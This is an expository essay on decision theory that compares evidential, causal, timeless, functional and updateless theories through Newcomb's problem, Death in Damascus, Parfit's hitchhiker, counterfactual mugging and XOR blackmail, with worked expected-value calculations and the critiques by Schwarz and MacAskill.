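According to the tickle defense, an evidential agent who knows her own beliefs and desires will reach causal verdicts. Skyrms tested this claim by applying his dynamics to evidential values in Newcomb's problem. As before, a and b are her credences that the opaque box is full if she takes one box and if she takes both, and one-boxing looks better to her when a exceeds b by more than 0.001. Skyrms assumed that the difference between a and b shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of what she will do, because by then she already has all the evidence her act could provide.

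Suppose she begins undecided, with a wide gap. One-boxing looks better, so she leans towards it, and the gap narrows as she grows surer. Just before she reaches certainty, the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing looks better, and she starts to lean back. She settles at being almost sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". If she had begun nearly certain of two-boxing, she would have ended there, but from many starting points the two theories still disagree.

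Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that Skyrms was wrong to tie the gap to certainty, because an agent can finish deliberating and still be undecided. If her act still carries information about the box, she has reason to keep deliberating even when the two acts have the same value. So he lets a and b move towards each other as she deliberates, whatever she currently expects to do, and assumes that they stay equal once they become equal.

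For example, an agent might start with a, her credence that the million is there if she takes one box, at 0.95 and b, her credence that it is there if she takes both, at 0.05. She then leans towards one box. When the credences have narrowed to 0.6 and 0.4, one-boxing is worth 600,000 and two-boxing 401,000, so she still leans towards one box. When both credences reach 0.5, the values are 500,000 and 501,000, and she switches to two-boxing. Huttegger shows that a broad class of such deliberative processes leads to two-boxing. The credences needn't become equal, provided they get close enough for two-boxing to have the higher value and keep it.

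Huttegger's result holds only if the agent acts with what he calls integrity, meaning that only her credences, her utilities and the decision rule she thinks correct determine her choice. If she believes that the predictor knows something about how she decides that she can't discover by reflection, the gap may remain, and she may take one box. Huttegger grants that this belief isn't irrational, but he thinks it leaves her in an uncomfortable position, watching her own choice partly as an outsider would.

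Lewis had objected to the tickle defense on the grounds that decision theory should also advise people who don't fully know themselves. Huttegger replies that he is comparing the best versions of two theories, so it is fair to use idealized agents. But a committed one-boxer can accept the whole model and keep her view, because she cares about a version of Newcomb's problem where her choice remains good evidence after she has thought everything through, and Huttegger's agent with integrity doesn't face that version.

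Khan applies the model to Death in Damascus. Let m be the traveler's credence that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and n her credence that he is there if she flees. With the fare back at 16, the evidential values are:

- V(stay) = 1,000m
- V(flee) = 1,000 × (1 − n) − 16

Staying is better whenever m + n is greater than 0.984. The evidential verdict here depends on the sum of the two credences, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depended on the difference between two credences, so closing the gap was enough to settle the verdict. Closing the gap here needn't change the sum, and it won't if the two credences approach each other at equal speed, which Khan considers the most plausible assumption.

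With a Death who is 90% reliable about either city, m is 0.1 and n is 0.9. They add up to 1, so the traveler becomes certain that she will stay. If they had added up to slightly less than 0.984, she would have become certain that she would flee. The causal deliberator, meanwhile, stops at a credence of 0.49 in fleeing. For the evidential agent to arrive there too, the credences must either add up to exactly 0.984, with her leaning already at 49%, or approach each other unevenly and at just the right speed relative to her changing inclination. Khan describes a reconciliation on these terms as forced. (In her own example survival is worth 10, the fare is 1 and Death is 99% reliable. She gives the causal balance as 0.474, though her payoffs put it at about 0.449.)

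The evidential traveler also ends up with a rather strange set of beliefs. She is certain she will stay in Damascus, yet she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. A causal agent with those credences would also stay, to save the fare. But the causal agent wouldn't reach them through the deliberation Joyce describes, in which she treats her growing confidence that she will stay as evidence that Death is in Damascus.

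### The timeless answer

Levinstein and Soares use functional decision theory, the later version of the timeless idea. Their traveler asks what would happen if her decision procedure output "flee" or "stay", and she takes Death's forecast to vary with that output. Death would probably be in Aleppo if the output were "flee" and in Damascus if it were "stay". With a 90% reliable Death, fleeing is worth 84 and staying 100, so she stays. Her answer is stable because she never imagines changing cities while the forecast remains the same. She also buys Ahmed's coin.

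Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might also recommend buying the coin, so they add a case meant as a counterexample to every standard version. The traveler can go to Damascus or Aleppo for free, or pay 1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death is an infallible predictor. Cheating him is worth 1,000, and if she dies on Olympus she gets a conversation with the gods worth 1,501.

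| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Both cities dominate Olympus, so a causal agent never climbs, and she dies in one of the cities and gets 0. Evidential and timeless agents climb and get 500. A causal theorist can still say that the climber would have done better in a city, given where Death actually went. As in Newcomb's problem, they disagree about whether that fact should guide her choice.

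The timeless agent doesn't press Egan's button either, provided that being a psychopath is a matter of how one is disposed to choose. Her decision procedure determines how she would choose, so if it led her to press, she would be a psychopath. Levinstein and Soares think the causal theorist's mistake is to treat whether the agent is a psychopath as a fixed fact.

That proviso matters a great deal. Joyce discussed a similar problem in which a gunman must decide whether to shoot a despot. Shooting is worth 10 if he hits and −30 if he misses, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of people have a brain lesion that steadies their nerves but makes their hands shake, so they always miss. Everyone else always hits. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, compared with 10% of the rest. Two-thirds of the people who shoot therefore have the lesion, so an evidential agent values shooting at about −17.

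Levinstein and Soares suppose that the lesion works partly by overriding the gunman's reasoning, and that when his reasoning does control the act, its output has no bearing on whether he has the lesion. He should then use the plain rate of 20%, which makes shooting worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so he shoots. They acknowledge that one could model the psychopath button in the same way. If psychopathy bypassed the woman's reasoning, and one person in a hundred were a psychopath, pressing would be worth 9 and the timeless agent would press. Applying the theory therefore requires already knowing which facts vary with the output of the agent's computation, and Levinstein and Soares concede that nobody yet has a full account of that.

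## How timeless decision theory reaches a choice

To apply the timeless rule, an agent has to know which facts vary with the output of its computation. Yudkowsky starts with an example of two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected them transistor by transistor and trusts them to work correctly. She hasn't done the multiplication, but a reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each a credence of 0.5.

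A causal graph represents each variable as a node, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. If two events are linked only by a common cause, they are independent once that cause is fully known. The observer already knows everything physical about both machines, so in an ordinary graph the two screens are independent, which gives a credence of 0.25 that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. A ticket paying $100 in that event would then be worth $25, but Yudkowsky points out that she wouldn't pay ten cents for it.

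He repairs the graph by adding a node for the unknown output of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents the observer's ignorance of arithmetic, not a physical cause, and this ignorance combines with her ignorance of physical facts according to the same rules. He defines a computation as an algorithm with all its inputs filled in, so 678 × 987 is a computation with only one answer, whereas "multiply by 987" is an algorithm that can give many.

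### The procedure

Yudkowsky treats a decision in the same way. Given an agent's beliefs and goals, her deliberation is a computation, and she doesn't know its output until she has finished. The timeless procedure then goes as follows:

1. Draw the causal graph of the problem, including whatever shaped the agent and whoever forecasts her choice.
2. Add a node for the unknown output of the computation she is now running.
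3. Draw an arrow from this node to every physical process that runs or models the computation, including the one that produces her own act.
4. Set the node to each possible output in turn and follow the arrows to see what else changes.
5. Calculate the expected utility in each case.
6. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

Yudkowsky describes the core of timeless decision theory's decision procedure only in words. He put off the formal algorithm because he wanted to add further steps related to Jeffrey's ratifiability test.

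To run the procedure on Newcomb's problem, he imagines Andy, a human mind that runs on a computer and can be copied exactly. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings, lets the copy choose, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. Andy chooses at 8. In the graph, arrows run from Andy at 7 to both the copy and Andy at 8, from the copy to the box, and from the box and Andy's act to the payoff. The new node, Andy's computation, also has arrows to the copy and to Andy at 8. Setting it to "one box" makes the copy take one box, so the opaque box is full and Andy gets $1,000,000. Setting it to "both" leaves him with $1,000.

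A predictor need not run an exact copy. As a schoolboy, Gauss knew that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one at a time, and a good predictor may likewise find a shortcut to Andy's answer. She can ignore the color of the walls, for example, if it makes no difference to how he reasons. For a predictor who is merely reliable, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast and attaches a probability that the two match. If that probability is 99%:

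- output "one box": 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- output "both": 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An evidential agent gets the same figures, because the act and the forecast are correlated through the node that the timeless agent sets. A causal agent sets a different node, the physical act at 8 o'clock, and removes every arrow leading into it, which leaves the forecast unchanged.

Yudkowsky thinks it is inconsistent for causal theorists to treat their own choices as a special case. He describes Bob, a causal theorist who watches a thousand rounds and correctly infers each player's winnings from the player's choice. When Bob plays, he removes the arrows into his own act from the causal diagram. Bob can answer that he is now asking what his act causes rather than what it goes along with. Medical researchers remove the arrows into a treatment for the same reason, by tossing a coin to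 assign it.

### Why the same procedure recommends chewing gum

The chewing-gum case needs an explanation of why people with the CGTA gene chew more. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would chew once the second study appeared, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. Yudkowsky therefore supposes that people without the gene run computation E, a naive evidential rule which outputs "avoid gum", and that the gene makes its carriers run computation X, which outputs "chew". Louie runs X, but he may not know it.

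In this graph, the gene has an arrow to throat abscesses. It also has an arrow to the act, because it determines which of the two computations controls what a person does. E and X each have an arrow to the act, but no arrow connects either of them to the gene. The gene can determine which computation Louie runs but can't change that computation's answer, just as buying a different calculator wouldn't change the product of 678 and 987.

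Suppose Louie gives a credence of 0.5 to having the gene. Using the death rates from the second study, his chance of dying is:

- if X outputs "chew": 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 11% = 50%
- if X outputs "avoid": 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

The 11% appears in both lines because, if Louie lacks the gene, E controls his act and he avoids gum whatever X outputs. Louie chews, and so does a causal agent with the same credence, though she puts her chance of dying at 48.5% because she imagines herself chewing even if she lacks the gene. In this population every chewer carries the gene, so a naive evidential agent compares an 89% chance of dying if she chews with an 11% chance if she doesn't, and refuses the gum.

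If X output "avoid", all the carriers would avoid gum, but they would still have the gene, and more of them would die. To think, "If only I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene," Louie would have to imagine that X gives a different answer in his case than in every other carrier's.

| | What the agent varies | Does the forecast vary with it? | Does the gene vary with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
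| EDT | Her evidence, by conditioning on the act | Yes | Yes |
| CDT | The physical act | No | No |
| TDT | The output of her computation | Yes | No |

### The functional version

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a formula for the rule. Let V be utility, x what the agent has observed, P her credences and G her graph. Each theory picks the act a that gives the highest value of one of these expectations:

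- EDT: E(V | act = a, x)
- CDT: E(V | do(act = a), x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The *do* operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a value, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. FDT(P, G, x) is the variable for the output of functional decision theory, given credences P, graph G and observations x. The agent's model therefore includes a variable for the result of a calculation she hasn't finished. This circularity is harmless because she only needs a name for the output and doesn't have to know its value.

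Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operator that took any logical sentence and returned the credences an agent should have if the sentence were true, but they couldn't define one. Instead, they require the agent's graph to show how every relevant variable depends on the output of her function, and then apply Pearl's operator to that graph. The formula is precise, but it doesn't explain how to work out those dependencies, which is the hardest part of the problem.

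In 2010, Yudkowsky described expected utility as "conditional upon" the computation's output, while FDT's formula sets that output. The two operations give the same result in his graphs because no arrow leads into the computation's node. But FDT drops the steps he had planned to add, since Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it needs no ratifiability test. FDT also has an agent who observes something switch to setting her function's output for that observation, which matters when she can see the forecast before she chooses.

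The 2017 version uses the term "subjunctive dependence" for the link between a function and whatever varies with its output. If two civilizations on opposite sides of the universe built calculators independently, both calculators would display the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048 because they compute the same function. What a scribe in Paris writes when copying a calculator's display also depends on the calculator's output, through ordinary causation. If that calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither color depends on the other, since choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

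Fiona, the paper's functional agent, can work out that agents like her take one box, so she is about 99% sure the million is there. She still takes one box because she never imagines changing her choice while the forecast remains the same, which is also why the timeless traveler stays in Damascus.

In the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion gives Fiona her taste for smoking and that she can't tell which tastes she has. If p is her credence that she has the lesion, the expected value of smoking is p × $1,000 higher than that of abstaining, because the function she is setting controls her act only if she has the lesion. They nevertheless call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers give it up. As in the gum case, if everyone in a population were an evidential agent, they would all abstain, and the correlation that is supposed to deter them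 from smoking would disappear.

### Supposing that mathematics is different

For every act the agent rejects, timeless decision theory requires a logical counterfactual, which is a claim about what would be true if a fixed computation gave an output that it does not give. If Fiona's function outputs "one box" given her beliefs, there is no possible world in which it outputs "both" given the same beliefs.

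In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains why he finds it troubling to suppose that a function has an output it doesn't have. Mathematicians do suppose false things, such as that there is a largest prime, to derive a contradiction. But they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. If Fiona supposed in this way that her function output "both", she could conclude that the opaque box was empty, that it held a million dollars, and that it contained a round square.

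She could refuse to draw such conclusions, but her credences would then break the rules of probability, because she would presumably remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that her supposition is false. This violation matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by Joyce, which derives expected utility maximization from more basic constraints on preference and belief, also applies to FDT. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes coherent credences.

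He also asks whether Fiona may hold fixed FDT's answer to an unrelated problem when she supposes that its answer to Newcomb's problem is different. If not, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

MacAskill (2019) makes the same objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that the laws of nature rest on mathematics, so the closest world where 6,288 + 1,048 isn't 7,336 may contain no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value for an agent to compare.

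Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the difficulty is technical. Their example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if it were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Fiona's task may be easier, since she only has to ask how things such as a forecast would change. Yudkowsky had also argued in 2010 that an agent who is still deciding doesn't know which of the outputs she imagines is the impossible one. On his view, even a tiny chance that more thought would change her mind is enough.

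This answer shows that people can be uncertain about mathematics, which few critics would deny. But a number theorist who is unsure about the twin prime conjecture can simply divide her credence between its being true and its being false, while Fiona also needs a rule for what else to change when she supposes that her function's output is different. That rule should change the contents of the box and leave the rest of arithmetic as it is. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences.

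Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares need an impossible supposition at all. An agent could ask what would be the case if she were the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is possible because such agents exist. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, that the agent imagines using a different decision function. They objected that the predictor forecast her actual function, so she would still have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved differently.

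Newcomb's problem does not seem to require a mathematically impossible supposition. If the agent had used a different function all along, the predictor would have examined an agent who used that function, and mathematics would be unchanged. Schwarz's suggestion helps less when the agent has an exact double on the far side of the universe with whom she shares no history. If she had been a different kind of agent, the double would have been the same. To make the double's choice vary with hers, the timeless theorist does seem to need the impossible supposition.

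### Does causal decision theory imagine impossible worlds too?

Yudkowsky argues that the objection applies to CDT itself. A causal agent in Andy's position imagines taking one box while the copy still takes both, even though both run the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048.

According to Schwarz, when causal theorists ask what would happen if the agent took one box, they imagine a world where her decision function also outputs "one box", not one where her act differs from its output. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, similarly argues that causal theorists don't hold fixed the whole initial state of the world, so they never have to consider a case where that state determines one act and the agent performs another.

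Schwarz is surely right about predictors who make mistakes. An agent who imagines one-boxing and finding the box empty is imagining what happens when the predictor is wrong. Yudkowsky's charge is stronger when the prediction is an exact copy running on faultless hardware, because the case then rules out a mismatch. A causal theorist can still imagine that something went wrong with the copy if she gives up the assumption that the hardware is faultless.

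Yudkowsky also argues that only timeless agents can test their predictions in the obvious way. A causal agent expects to find the box empty if he takes only that box. But if he does so once, out of curiosity, he will find a million dollars. Yudkowsky imagines a causal theorist proposing a different test, in which some outside force that the predictor didn't foresee presses the "one box" button for the agent. In that case the box is empty. Each test depends on one side's view of what it means to suppose a different act, so neither can settle which view is right. Yudkowsky accepts that no observation could refute any of the three theories, since they disagree only about the consequences of acts that nobody performs.

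### When two processes run the same computation

MacAskill imagines a calculator from a foreign country that is identical to an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. It displays −7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. If the minus sign means the same thing there as here, this machine computes the negative of the sum, which is a different algorithm. If people in that country use the sign for positive numbers, the two machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. He thinks there is no further fact about which algorithm the foreign machine runs. If so, there is also no fact about whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm, and FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem depends on an arbitrary choice of notation.

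A possible reply comes from Yudkowsky's calculators. The observer added a node because, even after inspecting both machines, she could still learn about one screen by looking at the other. The same is true with the foreign calculator. Anyone who sees −7,336 on it knows what the ordinary one will display, whatever the minus sign means and whether or not we call the algorithms the same. So the agent needs a reliable mapping from one output to the other.

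MacAskill also objects that, on most accounts of physical computation, a process runs every algorithm whose steps someone can map onto its states, and there are very many such mappings. If part of the US economy happened to match the steps of FDT, the economy would also be different in the world where FDT gave a different output, and this irrelevant difference would affect the value of the agent's choice.

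Yudkowsky's test gives a reason to leave the economy out. If someone can construct the mapping only by first working out both processes, learning the output of one tells her nothing new about the other. But this makes the link depend on what the observer can't calculate. As Yudkowsky says, an observer who knew every logical consequence of her beliefs would never be uncertain about a computation. Once she had inspected the machines, seeing one calculator's display would tell her nothing more about the other's, so by this test the two would not be linked. The test therefore captures how limited agents reason about calculators, but it is not an objective criterion for when two processes run the same computation.

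### Predictors who use something else

Most ways of predicting a choice don't involve running anything like the chooser's algorithm. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor knows only where the chooser comes from. Or the predictor might paint the clear box green because she knows green is the chooser's favorite color and he will find the box hard to leave behind. FDT would apparently treat such links as mere correlations and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill says the intuition for taking one box never depended on how the predictor works, so a theory that two-boxes in most Newcomb problems has lost much of its motivation.

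Yudkowsky's graph for the chewing-gum case fits the nationality example quite closely, with nationality in place of the gene. Nationality influences how a person decides and determines what the predictor puts in the box. As with Neal's surveys, the agent's output affects the box only if the predictor's statistics came from people who reason as the agent does. If the predictor bases the prediction on a childhood scar that bold people happen to have more often, no output of the agent's deliberation would have removed the scar, so under the timeless rule the agent takes both boxes.

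Abram Demski, who researches theories of this kind, suggested to MacAskill that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing when the predictor goes by scars. That is consistent, but one-boxers end up richer in this case too, so anyone drawn to one-boxing for that reason has the same reason to one-box here.

MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between predictors and other physical processes. Suppose some brain state tends to make people take one box and also, through some mechanism, causes money to be put in the box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the mechanism includes a person who looks at the brain state and puts in the money if it is the one-boxing kind. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends taking one box, and asks why adding the person should matter. Her understanding of what she is doing could be varied in tiny steps, and at some point a trivial physical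 change would reverse FDT's recommendation.

The graph doesn't support the presumption. A person who only checks for a brain state isn't modeling the agent's computation, so adding her changes nothing. The link between the computation and the forecast can also strengthen in tiny steps, because the arrow from one to the other carries a probability. The advice does reverse where setting the output to "one box" rather than "both" raises the chance of a full box by 0.001, as it does under the evidential rule, but at that point the two acts have equal expected value. However, using this answer requires specifying how strong the link is for a predictor who half understands what she is doing, and the theory provides no way to work that out.

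### What nobody has defined

Pearl showed how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares said in 2017 that no comparable treatment existed for subjunctive dependence, and that it wasn't clear whether Pearl's framework could accommodate one. They called this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy* in May 2020, brought subjunctive dependence into an academic journal but did not provide the missing treatment. MacAskill had called FDT "a promissory note" because, without such an account, nobody can derive its recommendations even in Newcomb's problem.

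Critics were still making the same complaint in 2026. Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT is too underspecified to give real recommendations, and that those it supposedly gives are extremely implausible. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a July 2026 post, calls the debate an impasse and proposes interpreting such theories as being about commitment.

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski replied that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for a family of theories, so some of its vagueness was deliberate. He also thinks that rival theories face similar problems. Evidential decision theory, for instance, runs into trouble when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. He argues that much of the dispute doesn't need logical counterfactuals. In a single-player problem with definite probabilities, an agent can compare whole policies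 using the credences she had before she observed anything. He grants that this method doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about logic.

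## Choosing after the prediction has been seen

In the predictor cases so far, the agent chooses without knowing what the predictor forecast. *Functional Decision Theory* takes a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes from Gary Drescher's 2006 book. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if he expects the agent to take only that box when she sees that both are full. The agent sees that both are full and must decide whether to leave the thousand behind.

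A causal agent takes both boxes, as before. An evidential agent now does the same, because her choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box. Once she has seen the million, she is certain it is there whatever she does, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 to her and taking both is worth $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks taking both is rational, although he accepts that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and most people who take both leave with a thousand.

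The cost of this choice falls mostly on agents who never see a full box. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that anyone who finds the second box empty takes the thousand. The average winnings from the two policies are:

- one box if both are full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010
- both boxes whatever she sees: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An evidential agent would therefore pay not to look. If she wore a blindfold and the predictor took it into account, she would face the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000. The blindfold is worth up to $979,000 to her. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, since economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects free information to make her worse off.

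### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people who would take both transparent boxes change their minds when they hear a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveler is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the traveler is lying. Being left in the desert is as bad for the traveler as losing $1,000,000.

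Once she is in the city, the causal agent sees nothing to gain by paying. The evidential agent agrees, because she already knows that she is safe. If they can foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them behind. On average, someone who would pay loses $10,990 ($990 in payments plus $10,000 for the 1% chance that the driver misjudges her), while someone who would refuse loses $990,000.

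Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hitchhiker's problem is the transparent Newcomb problem with different numbers. Subtracting $1,001,000 from every payoff in the transparent Newcomb problem turns an empty box into a loss of $1,000,000, one-boxing from a full box into a loss of $1,000, and two-boxing from a full box into 0. These are exactly the hitchhiker's payoffs, and subtracting the same sum from every outcome can't change what an agent should do.

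They suggest that people answer the two cases differently because the money is vivid in one story and death in the other, or because refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. A critic can accept the second explanation and still defend answering differently, since gratitude is a reason to pay the driver but not to leave money in a box. Anyone who feels that gratitude has different payoffs from those in the table.

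### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, is the rule to carry out the policy that looked best before the agent observed anything. If π is a policy, its value is:

U(π) = Σ P(w) × u(w, π)

Here w is one way that things outside her control could turn out, such as how a coin lands or whether the predictor makes a mistake. P(w) is her credence in w before any observation (her "prior"), and u(w, π) is how well she does in that case if she follows π. The two averages for the transparent boxes are calculated this way, so an updateless agent takes one box. She also pays the driver.

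An updateless agent uses her observations, because a policy can prescribe a different act for each of them, but she doesn't use them to reweight the possible histories when she compares policies. MacAskill imagines having once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, then tasting both kinds and preferring hummus. He argues that a theory that judges choices by the prior would have him order avocado. Demski replied, in a comment on MacAskill's essay, that the best policy by the prior is to order whichever filling one turns out to like.

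Usually the reweighting makes no difference. If someone learns that she likes hummus, her order has no effect on how lunch would have gone if she had liked avocado. The reweighting matters when an act after one observation affects the payoff in histories where the agent would have observed something else. For example, a tendency to take both boxes on seeing them full hurts the agent in the histories where one of them is empty.

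### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes an agent who is asked to pay without having already received a reward. A predictor she knows to be honest tells her that he tossed a fair coin and it came up tails, and asks her for $100. If it had come up heads, he would have given her $10,000, provided he had predicted that she would pay on tails. She had not heard of the arrangement before, and she will never meet him again.

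Under the prior probabilities, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero, so an updateless agent hands over the $100. Causal and evidential agents keep it, because the coin has already landed and paying would neither cause nor indicate anything good. Nesov also stipulates that the coin comes up tails in practically all parallel worlds, to rule out the idea that the agent might be paying to benefit luckier copies of herself.

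People's intuitions depend on how one describes the case. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky argues that most people would pay if such predictors were a regular part of life and often made the offer. But if the offer recurs, a causal agent may have reason to pay too, because paying now can improve her chances of a reward next time. A symmetrical version of the deal supports paying without this complication. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. Those who always pay gain $9,900 on every toss, while those who always refuse get nothing. A causal agent still refuses, because her payment on heads doesn't cause the prediction about what she would do on tails.

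One of the first commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. If r is the agent's prior chance of meeting this predictor instead of Nesov's, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − r) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × r, so paying is better only if r is below about 33%. Another commenter asked why someone already facing Nesov's predictor should care how likely she was to meet the other one. If she may take into account which predictor she met, it is hard to see why she must ignore how the coin landed.

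An updateless agent can answer that she doesn't take either kind of predictor into account when she weighs the histories, and that under most plausible priors she could name no reason why one kind would be much more likely than the other. The second part of this answer is weak because her choice depends on credences she held before she had any evidence about predictors, and UDT doesn't explain where those credences should come from.

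### XOR blackmail

The next case separates EDT from all the other theories. Yudkowsky and Soares take it from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A woman has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true and forecasts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter only if she has termites or will pay, but not both (a condition called "XOR" in logic). The letter explains all this. Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and the predictor never errs.

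| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; pays $1,000 | $10,990 |
| She would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing | $10,000 |

When the letter arrives, an evidential agent reasons that if she pays, the house must be sound, and if she refuses, it must have termites. She values paying at −1,000 and refusing at −1,000,000, so she pays. A causal agent with credence t that the house has termites values paying at −1,000,000t − 1,000 and refusing at −1,000,000t, so she refuses. An updateless agent compares the average value of each policy and also refuses.

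Of 10,000 payers, 100 have termites, and the other 9,900 receive the letter and lose $1,000 each. Paying gives no protection against termites, since 100 of 10,000 refusers have them too. Those 100 are the only refusers who receive the letter.

An evidentialist can reply that people who receive the letter and pay lose only $1,000, while those who receive it and refuse lose $1,000,000. That is correct, and it is the comparison her rule uses. But only an unlucky 1% of refusers receive the letter, compared with a lucky 99% of payers. An evidentialist who set her policy before the letter came would take this into account and choose to refuse.

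The tickle defense doesn't help her, because the letter creates the link between paying and termites, and that link remains even if she knows her own motives perfectly. Even if she is nearly certain that she will pay, she still thinks that refusing would mean that she has termites.

In LessWrong's *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling the case blackmail, since that isn't what people normally mean by the word. In his version of the letter, the predictor denies having put the termites there. The predictor threatens nothing, so a resolution never to give in to threats wouldn't apply.

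### What the timeless agent does with an observation

A timeless agent, like an updateless one, lets the forecast vary with the output of her computation. This doesn't guarantee that the two agree in all four cases, because the 2010 procedure doesn't specify how the timeless agent should combine what she has seen with the outputs she imagines. There are two natural ways to combine them.

She might hold the observation fixed, setting her output to each option in turn and considering only histories in which she sees what she in fact sees. She then takes both boxes when she can see the million, and she refuses to pay the driver once she is out of the desert. She pays the sender of the termite letter, because if her output is "pay", she could have received the letter only if her house is sound.

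Alternatively, she might first use the observation to update her beliefs about the things her output can't affect, then set the output and recalculate everything that depends on it, including the contents of the box in front of her. She reasons that if her computation output "both", the box would probably have been empty, so she takes only one. She pays the driver for the same reason. She refuses to pay in the termite case because her output doesn't affect whether the termites are there.

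She doesn't pay Nesov's predictor under either approach. The coin doesn't depend on her computation, so once she has seen tails, she gives heads a credence of 0 and the $10,000 no weight. The updateless agent keeps the probability of heads at one half. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* calls the timeless verdict on this case undefined.

| | CDT | EDT | TDT (2010 outline) | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
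| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | Take both | Open: both if she holds the observation fixed, one if she recalculates it | Take one |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Open: refuse if fixed, pay if recalculated | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Open, though both approaches lead to refusal | Pay |
| XOR blackmail, letter received | Refuse | Pay | Open: pay if fixed, refuse if recalculated | Refuse |

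Under the functional version, Fiona reaches the updateless answer in all four cases because she sets her function's output for what she has seen and keeps the original odds for everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a formula that ranks whole policies, as UDT does, but that the difference doesn't matter for the problems in their paper.

### Binding oneself in advance

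Causal and evidential agents can get many of the same benefits if they have warning. Before the predictor examines them, both would choose to bind themselves to take only one transparent box. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if she ever refuses to pay the $100. But such arrangements require foresight and usually cost something.

The philosopher Edward McClennen studied this loss in the 1980s. In an example that Yudkowsky recounts, Row first chooses whether to trust Column or protect himself, and Column then chooses whether to cooperate or exploit him. If Row trusts Column, the payoffs to Row and Column are 4 and 3 when she cooperates, and 1 and 4 when she exploits him. If Row protects himself, they are 3 and 1 when she cooperates, and 2 and 2 when she exploits him. Column does better by exploiting whichever Row chooses, so Row protects himself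 and each gets 2. Column would do better to give up 0.2 for a device that visibly prevents her from exploiting Row, since he would then trust her and she would get 2.8.

McClennen calls an agent "sophisticated" if she foresees what she will later want to do and arranges matters around it, like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. A "resolute" agent keeps to her plan without spending resources on such arrangements. He thinks it is better to be resolute.

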